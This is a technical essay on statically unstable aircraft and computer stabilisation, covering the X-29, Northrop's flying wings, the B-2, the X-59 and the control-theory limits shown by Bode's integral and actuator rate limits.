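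Few figures for the instability of fighters are public, and some are only recollections. Glenn Spacht, who led the X-29's design at Grumman, recalled to Johnsen that, of the three designs competing for the contract, an F-16 with forward-swept wings was about 5 per cent unstable, Rockwell's design about 15 per cent and Grumman's 35 per cent. Stein wrote that the Swedish Gripen diverged about half as fast as the X-29, which implies a doubling time of a little under a quarter of a second.

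Tomayko describes the F-22 fighter and the B-2, a flying-wing bomber, as naturally unstable, but gives no margins or doubling times. Detailed stability data for stealth aircraft are generally classified. Designers of stealth aircraft also accepted instability to make them harder to detect by radar. The surfaces that deflect radar on the F-117A, an early stealth aircraft, also disturb the airflow over it, and Tomayko argues that nobody could fly such a shape without active control.

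### The X-29

The X-29 project began as a test of forward-swept wings. Air on such a wing flows towards the body, so the outer part keeps producing lift after the inner part has stalled. The ailerons, which roll the aircraft, are near the wingtips, so they keep working. But the air also twists the tips upwards, which increases the load and twists them further, and above a certain speed this breaks the wing.

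In 1975 Norris Krone, a US Air Force officer, calculated how heavy a fighter's wing skins would have to be to prevent this. For wings swept forward 35 degrees, aluminium skins would weigh 3,500 pounds, but layered composite skins would weigh only 335. DARPA, the US defence research agency, took up the idea, and in December 1981 Grumman won an $87 million contract to build two aircraft.

Grumman saved money by using the front of an F-5A fighter, the main landing gear of an F-16 and an engine of the type that powered the F/A-18. The aircraft was 48 feet long, with a wingspan of 27 feet. A pair of canards, small movable wings just ahead of the main ones, provided most of the pitch control. Flaps on the wings and at the rear of the body also helped control pitch.

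Smith and Schroeder traced the X-29's instability to its canards, although CNN's account links it to the forward-swept wings. They wrote that the wings and body were neutrally stable without the canards. Earlier aircraft with forward-swept wings had flown with purely manual controls. Grumman first planned canards with 15 per cent of the wing's area, which would have made the aircraft 20 per cent unstable. But to control it in hard turns near the speed of sound, these canards would have had to move faster than existing actuators could move them. Grumman therefore enlarged them to 20 per cent of the wing's area, which raised the instability to 35 per cent.

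When Smith joined the project in 1982, he read several letters from technical experts warning the team not to fly the aircraft because it was too unstable. Smith agreed that no person could stabilise it. He gave a worst-case doubling time of 0.12 seconds, which corresponds to a pole of 5.8 radians per second, close to Stein's figure of 6. The formula above and the measurements by Gera and Grauer indicate that this worst case occurs at high subsonic speed and low altitude, although Johnsen places it in slow flight.

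The X-29's computers sent the control surfaces up to 40 commands a second, according to NASA's fact sheet *The X-29* (2003). (Stein gives the rate as 80.) With a pole of 6 and 40 commands a second, an error grows by 16 per cent between commands. It would more than triple before a person with a delay of 0.2 seconds could respond. Because the computers caught errors early, the corrections could be tiny. In steady flight, Schroeder could see no movement in the canards, though he had expected them to move a lot.

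Schroeder estimated that the aircraft would tumble if the computers stopped updating the controls for even part of a second. Gelzer told CNN that if all the computers had failed, the aircraft would have broken up before the pilot could eject. A Grumman study of hydraulic failure suggests that whether the pilot could eject in time would have depended on speed. Grumman assumed that a pilot could not pull the ejection handle at more than six times the force of gravity. At high speed, the aircraft would reach that level between 0.4 and 1.7 seconds after the controls lost power. Below 224 knots, it would never reach that level, so the pilot would have longer to get out.

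The X-29 first flew on 14 December 1984 and first exceeded the speed of sound a year later. Published totals for its flights differ, but the log that Johnsen reprints shows 254 flights by the first aircraft and 182 by the second, for a correct total of 436. The figure of 437 is one too high. The figure of 374 leaves out the second aircraft's 62 flights in 1992, and CNN's 422 counts only research flights, leaving out 14 others that NASA lists.

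No X-29 pilot ever had to eject. Johnsen writes that the control system never switched to a back-up mode by accident in flight, although the log includes a change to the analogue mode during a take-off in June 1992. The letter writers were right if they meant that a person could not fly the aircraft unaided, but they underestimated its computers.

The case for building another aircraft like it was weaker. The second X-29 responded well with its nose as much as 45 degrees above the oncoming air, and its pilots kept some control at 67 degrees. But NASA acknowledges that the aircraft did not show the overall reduction in drag that earlier studies had suggested, though a better design might. Low drag was one of the main reasons for accepting the instability. Meanwhile, air forces came to value stealth more, and engineers learned to improve control at steep angles by redirecting the engine's exhaust.

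### Three groups of aircraft

We can sort aircraft by asking what would happen if a pilot had unaided control of them.

| Group | Examples | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Unflyable without automatic stabilisation | X-29 over much of its speed range; probably the Gripen | Doubling times of about 0.12 seconds, and a little under 0.25 seconds |
| Flyable, but unsafe or tiring | Wright Flyers; Boeing's planned supersonic airliner after a failure of its stabilising system | Doubling times of 0.41 and 2.19 seconds for the Flyers, and a design minimum of six seconds for the airliner |
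| Stable, with fly-by-wire | Airbus A320; NASA's F-8 | Airframes that do not need a computer to stop them diverging |

The boundary between the first two groups is not sharp. At landing-approach speed, the X-29 diverges about as fast as the 1903 Wright Flyer did, so a very skilled pilot might hold it roughly level for a while at low speed, but landing it would still be unsafe. Where to place the Gripen is also a judgement, since people can control faster divergences in a laboratory.

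The table omits the F-16, F-22, F-117A and B-2 because their margins or general descriptions are not enough to determine how fast they diverge. They may well all belong in the first group. An estimated margin of 5 per cent for a design based on the F-16 is not enough to classify the F-16, because the doubling time also depends on speed, size and damping.

Pilots of a stable aircraft such as the A320 also depend on its computers, but only because its makers left out a full mechanical connection to the control surfaces. They could have used cables and hydraulic actuators, as they had on earlier airliners. Cables would not have helped on an X-29, because the pilot would still have been too slow to keep it stable.

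### Can people fly modern aircraft by hand?

Pilots can fly most light aircraft by hand because, as Tomayko notes, simple cables connect the cockpit controls to the control surfaces. Large aircraft need hydraulic power because the air pushes on their control surfaces too hard for human muscles, but the pilot still steers.

Some aircraft fall between full manual control and dependence on a computer. The B-47, a jet bomber from the 1940s, had automatic dampers to steady its motion. The F-111, F-14 and B-1 can change the sweep of their wings, and automatic systems keep their handling much the same as the wings move. Such equipment may make an aircraft safer or less tiring to fly even when the aircraft can fly without it.

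Speed does not make a fighter unstable. If the centre of lift is behind the centre of gravity, flying faster strengthens the force that brings the nose back after a disturbance. Tomayko argues that a pilot does not have enough time to steady a jet fighter at 1,000 knots, but this is true only if the fighter is sufficiently unstable.

The claim is also wrong about most airliners. In 1989, when Stein gave the lecture on which his article is based, Boeing and McDonnell Douglas both expected their next airliners to use fly-by-wire, but neither planned to make them statically unstable. Boeing's designers told him that an unstable airliner was unlikely unless it was supersonic. A supersonic airliner would face the same problem as the X-29, because an airframe balanced for efficient supersonic cruise could become severely unstable when it slowed to land.

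## Can a flying wing be flown by hand?

A flying wing carries its crew, engines, fuel and load inside the wing and has no separate body or tail. Pilots have flown tailless aircraft by hand since 1910, and some were notably steady. Northrop's YB-49, a jet bomber that first flew in 1947, could also be flown by hand, but it was too unsteady to bomb accurately and could tumble if it stalled. The B-2 stealth bomber depends on computers. A flying wing can be stable without a computer, but only if the designer gives up some lift, some control power and some freedom in loading.

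### How a wing can do the work of a tail

An ordinary tail steadies an aircraft in pitch and yaw. With a horizontal tail, the extra lift from a gust acts behind the centre of gravity. The vertical fin corrects a sideways swing of the nose, as feathers keep an arrow straight. Both surfaces also damp rotation.

Without a tail, the wing has to provide all of this. As on any stable aircraft, the centre of gravity has to lie ahead of the aerodynamic centre, the point where changes in lift act. If the distance between them is d and the lift is L, the lift turns the nose down with a moment of L·d. Level flight then needs an equal nose-up moment, M₀, from the shape of the wing itself:

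M₀ = L·d

If a gust raises the lift by a tenth, the nose-down moment from the lift also rises by a tenth. The nose-up moment at zero lift, M₀, stays the same, so the nose drops back. An ordinary curved wing cannot balance like this because its M₀ turns the nose down.

One way to get a nose-up moment is to curve the rear edge of the wing upwards, so that the passing air presses it down. Engineers call this shape a reflexed aerofoil. Another way is to sweep the wing back, which puts the tips behind the centre of gravity, and to twist the tips nose-down. The twisted tips lift less than the rest of the wing, or even push downwards, so they act as small tailplanes.

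Jones (1941), writing for NACA, the American research agency that later became NASA, concluded that a tailless aircraft could be stable and controllable enough without sweep. Most designers swept the wing anyway. *An Interim Report on the Stability and Control of Tailless Airplanes* (Donlan, NACA, 1944) gives the main reasons. Control surfaces at the tips of a swept wing have a longer lever arm, and landing flaps at its centre add lift without tipping the nose down much.

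Yaw is harder to control, because a fin on a flying wing sits only a short way behind the centre of gravity. Jack Northrop, the American designer who did most to develop the type, described his solution in a London lecture, *The Development of All-Wing Aircraft* (Northrop, 1947). After flying 25 or 30 arrangements, he chose a flap at each wingtip that splits into an upper and a lower half. Opening the right-hand flap drags the right wing back and turns the nose to the right. The drag acts on a lever nearly half the span long, and half the span of his XB-35 bomber was about 86 feet. These drag rudders do little when they are only slightly open.

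### What stability without a tail costs

Northrop wanted a flying wing because it has little drag. The drag coefficient measures drag after allowing for wing area and speed. He put the average minimum drag coefficient of large conventional aircraft at about 0.023, compared with 0.0113 for the XB-35. He calculated that a propeller-driven flying wing would fly 13 to 33 per cent farther on the same fuel.

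A flying wing also produces less lift in a slow landing, because the pilot has to raise the control surfaces on its rear edge to hold the nose up. Northrop gave a maximum lift coefficient of about 1.5 for a balanced flying wing and 2.3 for a conventional aircraft. At the same weight, a flying wing would therefore have to land about 24 per cent faster than a conventional aircraft with the same wing area, or have a wing about 50 per cent larger to land at the same speed.

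A flying wing also has tighter loading limits. The XB-35's centre of gravity could move by only 5 or 6 per cent of the wing's average chord (its width from front to back), compared with 10 or 12 per cent on a conventional aircraft. Northrop thought this comparison overstated the problem, because his wing had a longer chord and the crew could spread fuel and bombs along the span.

Donlan suggested static margins of 2 to 8 per cent. With a larger margin, the elevators might not be able to lift the nosewheel for take-off. A wing without a tail has little damping in pitch, and NACA's tests with free-flying models showed that a serious instability could develop as soon as the margin fell below zero. Donlan therefore advised that the centre of gravity should never move behind the aerodynamic centre.

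A swept-back wing tends to stall first at the tips, because air drifts outwards along it. The tips are at the back, so losing lift there raises the nose, which deepens the stall. Slats along the front edge can prevent this, but Donlan reported that they had to cover 30 to 50 per cent of the span. The elevators also tend to float upwards at high angles of attack, which can reverse the force the pilot feels on the stick. On the XB-35, Northrop used hydraulic actuators that the air could not push back, and added artificial feel to the stick.

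### Dunne, the Hortens and Northrop's early wings

John William Dunne, a British Army officer, wanted an aircraft that would fly steadily by itself. His D.5 biplane of 1910 had swept wings that twisted progressively towards the tips, with upright fins between the upper and lower wingtips. Orville Wright watched it fly. An American company later built Dunne's D.8 under licence. According to a history by Edwards AFB, the US Air Force's test base in California, a passenger found the aircraft remarkably stable and easy to control.

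In Germany, the brothers Walter and Reimar Horten flew their first tailless glider in 1933 and then built a series of flying wings with no fins. They swept and twisted the wings so that lift decreased gradually towards the tips. During the war they also built a twin-jet fighter, whose test pilot, Erwin Ziller, died in a crash after an engine failed. Northrop later wrote that many of the Hortens' conclusions were surprisingly similar to his own.

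Northrop's first true flying wing, the N-1M, flew in 1940 and made more than 200 flights. His engineers could adjust its sweep, the droop of its tips and its centre of gravity. Northrop reported that it was never uncontrollable or unduly difficult to fly. Its engines were a bigger problem because they overheated inside the wing.

The first N-9M, a piloted one-third-scale model of the planned bomber, crashed after about 30 hours of flying and killed its pilot. The wreckage showed that it had been spinning when it hit the ground. Northrop later found in tests that the type could recover from a spin, but only if the pilot used the ailerons rather than the elevator. The parachutes fitted to stop a spin were too small and in the wrong place.

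Glen Edwards, an Army test pilot, flew the N-9M flying wing in 1946. Smithsonian magazine's *The Edwards Diaries* compares his official report with his private diary. In the report, he wrote that the aircraft flew far better than most people would expect, but he also found that after turbulence it swung back and forth four or five times before he could get it back on its heading. In his diary, he added that it would take "a good bit of practice" to fly it really well.

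The full-sized XB-35 first flew in June 1946. It had a span of 172 feet and weighed up to 100 tons. Its propellers and gearboxes failed so often that it flew only 36 hours in total. Northrop reported no trouble with the airframe, but acknowledged that nobody had yet tried violent manoeuvres or measured its stability exactly.

### The YB-49 as a bomber

Northrop made the YB-49 by replacing the XB-35's piston engines with eight jets. The propellers and their housings had helped steady the XB-35 in yaw, so he added four small fins to do the same job. Company and Air Force pilots flew the first of the two YB-49s for about 270 hours, which shows that people could fly it by hand.

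The YB-49 flying wing was hard to fly accurately. Baker (2001) reports in *Clipped Wings*, a study based on declassified records and interviews, that experienced bombardiers missed by 3,000 feet on average, about twice as far as with other bombers. A bomber has to settle into straight and level flight before dropping its bombs. The B-29, a wartime propeller bomber, always did this in under 45 seconds, while the YB-49 without an autopilot took over four minutes at best.

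A flying wing that is safe to fly may still be a poor bomber. Its path can wander by a degree without endangering anyone, but an error that small can make a bomb miss its target. If a bomber flying at 360 knots is one degree off its path when it releases a bomb, the bomb leaves with a sideways speed of about 3.2 metres per second. From 30,000 feet it falls for about 43 seconds, if we ignore air resistance, and lands 140 metres to one side.

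Much of the unsteadiness came from the Dutch roll, in which the nose swings from side to side while the wings rock. Northrop gave its period on the XB-35 as about ten seconds. A pilot who reacts in 0.2 seconds has ample time to respond to such a slow swing, and engineers usually assumed that it needed little damping. But Northrop pointed out that a flying wing with a weak rudder might take about as long to respond to the rudder as to complete a swing. Steering would then be extremely difficult, because most of the delay would be in the aircraft and quicker reactions could not remove it.

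For a bombing run, Northrop proposed either using an autopilot to damp the yaw or opening both drag rudders at once. With both open, a swing of the nose to the right moves the left wingtip forwards. The left rudder then produces more drag than the right and pulls the nose back to the left. Northrop wrote that this stopped the oscillation completely on the XB-35, although it added drag.

The YB-49 had an automatic yaw damper, but its pilots disagreed about how well it worked. Max Stanley, the company's test pilot, maintained that it brought the swings within military limits. Russ Schleeh, who flew the Air Force's bombing tests, told Baker that he had made eleven flights, with and without the autopilot, and that the bombing was very poor. Both could be right, because according to Baker the stabilising system fixed some of the yaw problems but none of the pitch problems, and accurate bombing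 requires steadiness in both. Fuel sloshing in tanks without baffles also rocked the pilots back and forth in their seats, but this was a fault of the conversion, not of the flying wing.

In *Above and Beyond* (Cardenas and Busha, 2009), Robert Cardenas, who tested both YB-49s for the Air Force, described the aircraft as "marginally stable about all three axes" and liable to become unstable with the centre of gravity far back. He also thought human senses and reactions were too slow to keep up with it. The ten-second swing does not support that explanation, at least for yaw in normal flight. Low damping and weak controls explain the bombing results better.

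### The crash and the cancellation

On 5 June 1948 the second YB-49 broke up over the Californian desert, killing Edwards, aircraft commander Daniel Forbes and three others. Investigators found that the structure had failed in the air but could not identify a specific cause. The crew had planned a series of stalls at increasing engine power. According to a memo in the investigation's records, which Baker quotes, the pilot was reluctant to attempt the stalls at higher power.

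Cardenas had already had a narrow escape. In his 2009 account, he slowed the aircraft until it stalled at 20,000 feet, and it pitched violently forwards and tumbled. With no useful airflow over the control surfaces, he applied full power on the left side only, which turned the tumble into an upside-down spin. He recovered at about 800 feet. In an earlier account, quoted in Smithsonian magazine, the aircraft fell tail-first and tumbled backwards. Both accounts agree that a stall led to a tumble and that he advised against stalling the aircraft on purpose.

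Engineers knew that a flying wing might tumble. Donlan reported in 1944 that tailless models could keep tumbling once forced into a tumble, that a small static margin made this more likely, and that the normal controls then did little to stop it. Northrop told his London audience in 1947 that his models never tumbled from an ordinary stall. He said they might tumble after sliding tail-first, but he did not expect a bomber pilot to try that.

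In Smithsonian magazine's reconstruction, Forbes stalled, slid backwards and lost control, and the outer wings tore off as he tried to level out. This fits Cardenas's experience and the flight plan, but it remains an inference. Schleeh, watching from the ground, saw the aircraft tumbling, but it was already in at least two pieces, so the tumbling may have begun after the break-up. A company pilot later stalled the surviving YB-49 safely at high altitude. If a tumble did cause the crash, faster corrections would probably not have saved the aircraft, since the control surfaces had lost their effect, but a system that kept the pilot from stalling might have.

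After the crash, the Air Force still ordered 30 reconnaissance versions later that summer, but it cancelled the order in January 1949. Thirty years later, Jack Northrop claimed that the Secretary of the Air Force, Stuart Symington, had cancelled it because Northrop refused to merge his company with a rival, Convair. His former chairman confirmed that Symington had threatened them at a meeting.

Symington denied it, and Baker concluded that the cancellation was sound. President Truman had cut the military budget, and the Air Force wanted 39 more of Convair's B-36 bombers, which could reach the Soviet Union from America. To pay for them, a board of generals cancelled six types of aircraft from four companies, including one from Convair. The YB-49 also could not carry the atomic bombs of the time. Baker relied partly on the memories of Air Force leaders who had reason to defend the decision,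 but the budget records and the size of the bomb bays independently support the conclusion. The National Interest's *The YB-49 Bomber Suffered a Run of Bad Luck* reports that no meaningful evidence has emerged for rumours that somebody sabotaged the prototypes.

Instability was therefore one of several points against the aircraft. An Air Force general told Congress in 1949 that the design tended to yaw and pitch and that engineers could undoubtedly have solved such problems in time.

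### The B-2 and B-21

Designers returned to the flying wing to make aircraft harder to detect by radar. Radar detects the part of its signal that bounces straight back. The sides of a fuselage and an upright fin reflect the signal well, and the corner where a fin meets a wing at a right angle returns it towards its source from many directions. A flying wing has no such corners, and its long straight edges send most of the reflection in a few directions, away from the radar.

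According to Smithsonian magazine, Northrop's engineers said that they designed the B-2 from scratch and that its shape came out of stealth research, though people often describe it as a descendant of the older YB-49 bomber. The two aircraft have the same 172-foot span.

The B-2's designers left out even the small fins that the YB-49 had. Northrop had found that a swept wing has some natural stability in yaw, but not enough for satisfactory flying in all conditions. A wing without fins therefore needs automatic help most clearly in yaw. In 1944 Donlan had described an automatic pilot that would sense when the aircraft was slipping sideways and move the directional controls to bring the nose back, as a fin would. He believed this would work but knew of no flight tests.

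Northrop made a similar suggestion for pitch in 1947, which was to put the centre of gravity behind the aerodynamic centre and leave stability to "highly reliable (and perhaps duplicate) automatic pilots". He admitted that the idea might seem "a bit horrifying". The control surfaces would then move down to balance the aircraft, adding lift instead of reducing it. He thought the maximum lift coefficient might rise from 1.5 to about 2.0, which would recover most of what the flying wing had lost.

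The B-2 relies on fly-by-wire for stability in pitch. It is unclear whether a pilot could hold it level for a while without the computers, because no figure has been published for how quickly a pitch disturbance doubles in size. In service, the crew can only fly the aircraft through the computers, and in 2008 a B-2 crashed on take-off after its computers received wrong air data.

Even less is known about the B-21, Northrop Grumman's successor to the B-2, which first flew in November 2023. Photographs show another swept flying wing without fins, so it must have the same difficulty in yaw. The US Air Force has not published figures for the aircraft's stability, so nobody outside the programme can say whether it is stable in pitch.

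### Blended-wing-body airliners

Passengers take up a lot of room for their weight. Northrop allowed 40 cubic feet for each one, or about 5 pounds per cubic foot, which is a quarter to half the density of ordinary air cargo. A plain wing has to be very large before people can stand up inside it. A blended wing body has a thicker middle section that forms a broad, flat cabin, with thinner wings on either side.

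No such airliner has entered service. Boeing and NASA tested the shape between 2007 and 2013 with the X-48, an unmanned aircraft with a span of about 20 feet. A pilot on the ground flew it through its flight-control computers. With their help, the pilot could control the aircraft well at low speed, including near the stall. The tests did not show how a full-sized version would handle without the computers.

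JetZero, a Californian company, has the most advanced project for a full-sized aircraft. In 2023 the US Air Force chose it to build a demonstrator, with a first flight planned for 2027. The company intends to follow this with an airliner for about 250 passengers. The aircraft will have fly-by-wire controls. JetZero also plans a nose leg that extends during the take-off run to tilt the wing upwards, so that the control surfaces do not have to lift the nose by themselves. Donlan mentioned the same idea in 1944 as a way to compensate for the weak elevators of tailless aircraft.

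An airliner's makers cannot simply copy the B-2, because the US rule on stability augmentation requires an airliner to remain safely controllable after any single failure of the stabilising system. JetZero could meet this rule with an airframe that pilots can still control when the system fails, though it would give up some lift and loading range. Or it could make the airframe less stable and provide enough back-up computers, sensors and actuators that no single failure removes the stabilisation.

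## What can a stabilising computer not do?

A stabilising computer cannot reduce the effect of every disturbance. When it steadies an aircraft against slow disturbances, it amplifies some faster ones, and the amplification grows with the aircraft's instability. The X-29 flew only under an exemption from the usual military safety margins. The computer also cannot move a control surface farther or faster than the actuator allows, so no control program can recover from a large enough upset. Two Swedish Gripen fighters and an American YF-22 crashed after their control surfaces failed to keep up with the commands.

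### Why feedback makes some errors worse

Suppose gusts rock an aircraft's nose up and down at a steady frequency. The sensitivity at that frequency is the size of the error with feedback divided by its size without. A sensitivity of 0.1 means feedback removes nine tenths of the error, and a sensitivity of 2 means it doubles the error. Feedback can enlarge the error when the gusts are so quick that a correction comes late and adds to the next swing.

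In 1945 Hendrik Bode, an American engineer, published a theorem about the total effect. Take the natural logarithm of the sensitivity, which is negative where feedback helps and positive where it hurts, and add it up over all frequencies. For a stable vehicle with a stable controller, the total is zero. For a vehicle with one unstable pole p, the total is larger:

∫ ln|S(ω)| dω = π·p

Here S is the sensitivity at frequency ω, and the integral runs from zero to infinity. The result holds for every controller that stabilises the vehicle. Stein compared the designer to someone digging a ditch, who can move dirt but never get rid of it. Lowering the sensitivity at some frequencies raises it at others, and the integral is larger for an unstable aircraft.

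A stronger controller can give worse results, even on a stable vehicle. *What's New is What's Old*, by Ruth, Lebsock and Dennehy, describes how engineers adjusted SORCE, a satellite for studying the Sun. They first strengthened its control loop as far as the usual margins allowed, but the loop amplified the noise from the satellite's star trackers. Halving the loop's bandwidth made the satellite point more accurately.

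Ruth and colleagues also compared missile-like airframes with similar control loops. The peak sensitivity was 2.3 for an airframe with a pole at 7.3 radians per second and 2.9 for one with a pole at 12.9. Stabilising the second airframe left the designer little freedom to improve how it followed commands or resisted gusts.

### Available bandwidth and the X-29

A designer can spread the extra sensitivity over only a limited range of frequencies, because real hardware responds predictably only up to a certain frequency, called the available bandwidth. If the loop responded exactly as designed at very high frequencies, the designer could in principle spread the sensitivity over an infinite range, too thinly for anyone to notice.

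Stein estimated this limit at about 120 radians per second for the X-29's sensors, 100 for the airflow, 70 for the actuators when they make small movements, and 30 to 40 for the computers. The fuselage of a typical fighter starts to bend noticeably at about 40. The slowest parts limit the whole loop, so he used 40.

He then worked out the lowest peak that the sensitivity could have. He assumed that it rises in proportion to frequency up to a value W₁, the performance bandwidth, below which the aircraft should follow commands well. It then stays at its peak, M, up to the available bandwidth, Wₐ, and equals 1 at higher frequencies. The part of Bode's integral below W₁ is W₁(ln M − 1), and the part between W₁ and Wₐ is (Wₐ − W₁)·ln M. Setting their sum equal to πp gives

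M = exp[(πp + W₁) / Wₐ]

For the X-29, Stein used a pole of 6, a performance bandwidth of 3 and an available bandwidth of 40. The peak is then e^(21.85/40), or about 1.73, so the control system increases errors by at least 73 per cent at some frequencies.

A high peak also leaves less room for mistakes in the designers' models. US military rules normally require a phase margin of 45 degrees, which means the loop must stay stable even if its response lags by an extra eighth of a cycle at the frequency where a signal keeps its size after one trip round the loop. A peak of M guarantees a phase margin of at least 2·arcsin(1/(2M)), which is 45 degrees if M is 1.31 but only 34 degrees if M is 1.73. The true margin can be larger, but when Stein worked out a complete control loop of this kind, its margin was only 35 degrees.

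Several design teams had tried to meet the 45-degree rule on the X-29, and they argued heatedly about what the others were doing wrong. Stein argued that a short calculation first would have shown them how hard the task was. He suggested that the available bandwidth should be at least ten times the unstable pole, but on the X-29 it was less than seven times.

The formula also allows a rough comparison with a human pilot. Stein put a person's available bandwidth at 10 to 15 radians per second. If we take 12 and set W₁ to zero, which requires only that the pilot keep control, the peak is about 1.6 for the 1903 Wright Flyer and 4.8 for the X-29. A peak of 4.8 guarantees a phase margin of only 12 degrees. The X-29's peak depends heavily on the assumed bandwidth, ranging from 6.6 at 10 radians per second to 3.5 at 15.

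With an available bandwidth of 40 and W₁ still at zero, the X-29's peak falls to 1.6. By this measure, stabilising the X-29 with its computers was about as delicate as stabilising the 1903 Flyer by hand, because the X-29's divergence and its control system's response were both about three and a half times as fast.

### How well the formula predicts real aircraft

Grauer checked Stein's argument against NASA's detailed models of the X-29. He agreed that 40 radians per second was reasonable but disagreed about where the figure came from. According to NASA's documents, the structure did not start to flex until about 70 radians per second. The computers were also fast enough. They ran 80 times a second, alternating between pitch and the sideways motions, so each got 40 updates a second.

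Grauer traced the limit to the actuators and the control program together. The actuators alone began to lag at about 20 radians per second. With a basic control program, the available bandwidth was about 25, and lag from the sensors and filters cut it to about 16. The designers then raised it to 40 by adding lead, the kind of anticipation pilots use. The available bandwidth depends partly on the control program, whereas Stein had treated it as a fixed property of the hardware. A designer who used the actuators' figure of 20 at the start of the project would have predicted a peak of 3.0 instead of 1.73.

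The table compares Stein's formula with Grauer's results for the X-29's main digital system and its analogue back-up. The formula uses the same bandwidths as before, 3 and 40. The last column converts the phase margin into the extra delay that would make the loop unstable.

| Flight condition | System | Unstable pole (rad/s) | Peak from formula | Peak in model | Phase margin (degrees) | Extra delay (seconds) |
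|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing approach | Digital | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 49 | 0.20 |
| Landing approach | Analogue | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 46 | 0.26 |
| Mach 0.7, 20,000 feet | Digital | 2.9 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 45 | 0.09 |
| Mach 0.7, 20,000 feet | Analogue | 3.1 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 39 | 0.08 |
| Mach 0.9, 8,000 feet | Digital | 5.1 | 1.6 | 2.7 | 35 | 0.04 |
| Mach 0.9, 8,000 feet | Analogue | 5.2 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 35 | 0.06 |

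The models were less robust than Stein's formula implied, especially at high speed. At Mach 0.9 (nine-tenths of the speed of sound), an extra delay of about 0.04 seconds would have destabilised the digital system. Making its corrections about 1.8 times as strong would also have destabilised it. At less than half their strength, the corrections would have been too weak to stop the divergence.

Grauer then applied the method to the X-59, which NASA and Lockheed Martin built to fly faster than sound without a loud boom. The aircraft is statically unstable, with a pole of up to 3.1 radians per second, so errors can double in about 0.22 seconds. It diverges about half as fast as the X-29 and uses the same type of actuator, so it might seem much easier to control.

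But its structure starts to flex at around 33 radians per second, about half the X-29's figure. The designers could not simply add phase lead as they had on the X-29, because they had a narrower range of frequencies in which they could safely control the aircraft. For a pole of 2, Stein's formula with plausible hardware figures gives a peak of 1.3 to 1.9, while Grauer's curve, fitted to models of 203 flight conditions, gives about 2.3.

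The X-59's engineers had trouble meeting the standard military margins in some conditions. They set lower requirements because the standard ones are meant to cover a military aircraft's whole working life. Grauer found that the margins in the detailed models were acceptable, although the peak sensitivities looked discouraging. He concluded that Stein's method gives useful insight into the limits of control but is "too imprecise" to set the margins for a real design. Engineers still need detailed models and simulations to set them.

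The X-59 has since flown with this control system, first on 28 October 2025 (D'Urso, *NASA’s X-59 QueSST Heads to Kennedy Space Center*, 2026). It made its first supersonic flight on 5 June 2026 (NASA, *Supersonic!*, 2026) and reached Mach 1.4 at 55,000 feet a week later (Aviation Week, *NASA X-59 Flies At Mach 1.4 ‘Mission Conditions’*, 2026). In October, NASA (2026) reported six flights in one week and published an image from the aircraft's display showing Mach 1.53.

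AIN's *X-59 Heads to Florida as NASA Marks One-year First-flight Anniversary* (2026) reports that the X-59 made more than 40 flights in its first year of flying. Ryan's *NASA Takes Ownership of X-59 Supersonic Aircraft* (2026) reports that NASA took over ownership in November and is preparing to measure the aircraft's sound. The flights support the decision to accept lower margins, though a safe flight does not show how much margin was left.

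### Why an upset can be too large to correct

Control surfaces can turn only so far and so fast, but the calculations so far assume that they follow the computer's every command. Stein stressed that, with these limits, a controller can stabilise an unstable vehicle only if the initial error is not too large.

In the simplest kind of divergence, an error x grows at the rate p·x, and the controls can push it back at a rate of at most U. Once x is greater than U/p, the error keeps growing even with full control. If the pole p is 6 per second and the controls can push the nose back at up to 60 degrees per second, the computer cannot recover the aircraft from an error of more than 10 degrees.

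A rate limit shrinks this region, because the error keeps growing while the surface moves. If the correction builds up steadily from zero at a rate R, the largest recoverable error is

x = (R/p²)·(1 − e^(−pU/R))

If the surface in the example takes a quarter of a second to reach full deflection, R is 240 degrees per second squared and the boundary falls from 10 degrees to 5.2 degrees. This assumes that the surface starts from neutral and immediately moves the right way. If it starts deflected the wrong way, the boundary is even lower.

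Designers therefore have to check that the worst expected gust will not take the aircraft past the boundary, and they have to limit the pilot's commands. In Stein's simulation of an X-29-like controller, the aircraft followed small commands, though it overshot them by about 100 per cent. With larger commands, the control surfaces reached their maximum speed, and a slight further increase made the aircraft diverge.

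Stein saw the same pattern in the 1986 Chernobyl accident. At low power, the reactor was unstable, with a pole of 1.5 to 2 per second. When the power began to rise, the automatic controller inserted all the control rods available to it at full speed, but they moved too slowly to stop the rise.

### How a rate limit leads to pilot-induced oscillation

A pilot can make an actuator reach its rate limit without knowing it. The US National Research Council's *Varieties of Aircraft-Pilot Coupling Experience* (1997) explains that the control surface follows small stick movements with very little lag, but larger ones require it to move faster than the actuator can drive it. When the pilot reverses the stick, the surface is still catching up with the previous command, so it keeps moving the wrong way. Because the aircraft responds late, the pilot pushes harder, and the surface falls further behind.

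The extra lag can appear suddenly. If a pilot moves the stick back and forth once every 1.5 seconds, commanding swings of up to 14 degrees either way, a surface that can move at 60 degrees per second can just keep up. If the pilot doubles the size of the commands, the surface lags by about 0.15 seconds, nearly as long as a person's reaction time.

On older aircraft, the stick became stiff when the actuators could not keep up. In most fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot has no physical connection to the actuators and gets no such warning.

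US Navy tests of an F-14 fighter with a back-up control unit showed that good handling can be misleading. The unit reduced the maximum speed of the tail surfaces from 35 to 10 degrees per second. The testers flew the F-14 gradually closer to a tanker to see whether it could refuel, and it handled well until it was about five feet from the fuel hose's basket. When it made contact, it began to pitch so violently that it rose above the tanker's tail and banked to 90 degrees. Recordings from a later, similar test showed that the pilot's stick movements had tripled in the last seconds, as the pilot switched from flying in formation to aiming at the basket.

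Standard calculations can also fail to predict the danger if they leave out rate limits. In *Pilot-Induced Oscillations and Control Surface Rate Limiting*, Klyde (2022) analysed a severe oscillation during a landing of the X-15, a rocket-powered research aircraft that should have handled well by the usual measures.

### The Gripen and YF-22 accidents

The first Gripen accident was on 2 February 1989, when a prototype crashed while landing on one of its first test flights. The pilot had only minor injuries. According to Stein, the aircraft went into unstable oscillations when its actuators reached their limits. The control hardware had apparently not failed, so spare computers running the same program would not have helped. Saab, the manufacturer, redesigned the control program.

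A second Gripen crashed in August 1993, during a public display in Stockholm. According to the National Research Council, the pilot rolled the aircraft sharply to level the wings before accelerating past the crowd. This took the control surfaces to their maximum deflection and, shortly afterwards, to the fastest they could move. When the aircraft rolled farther than expected, the pilot fully reversed the stick, which required still more of the surfaces.

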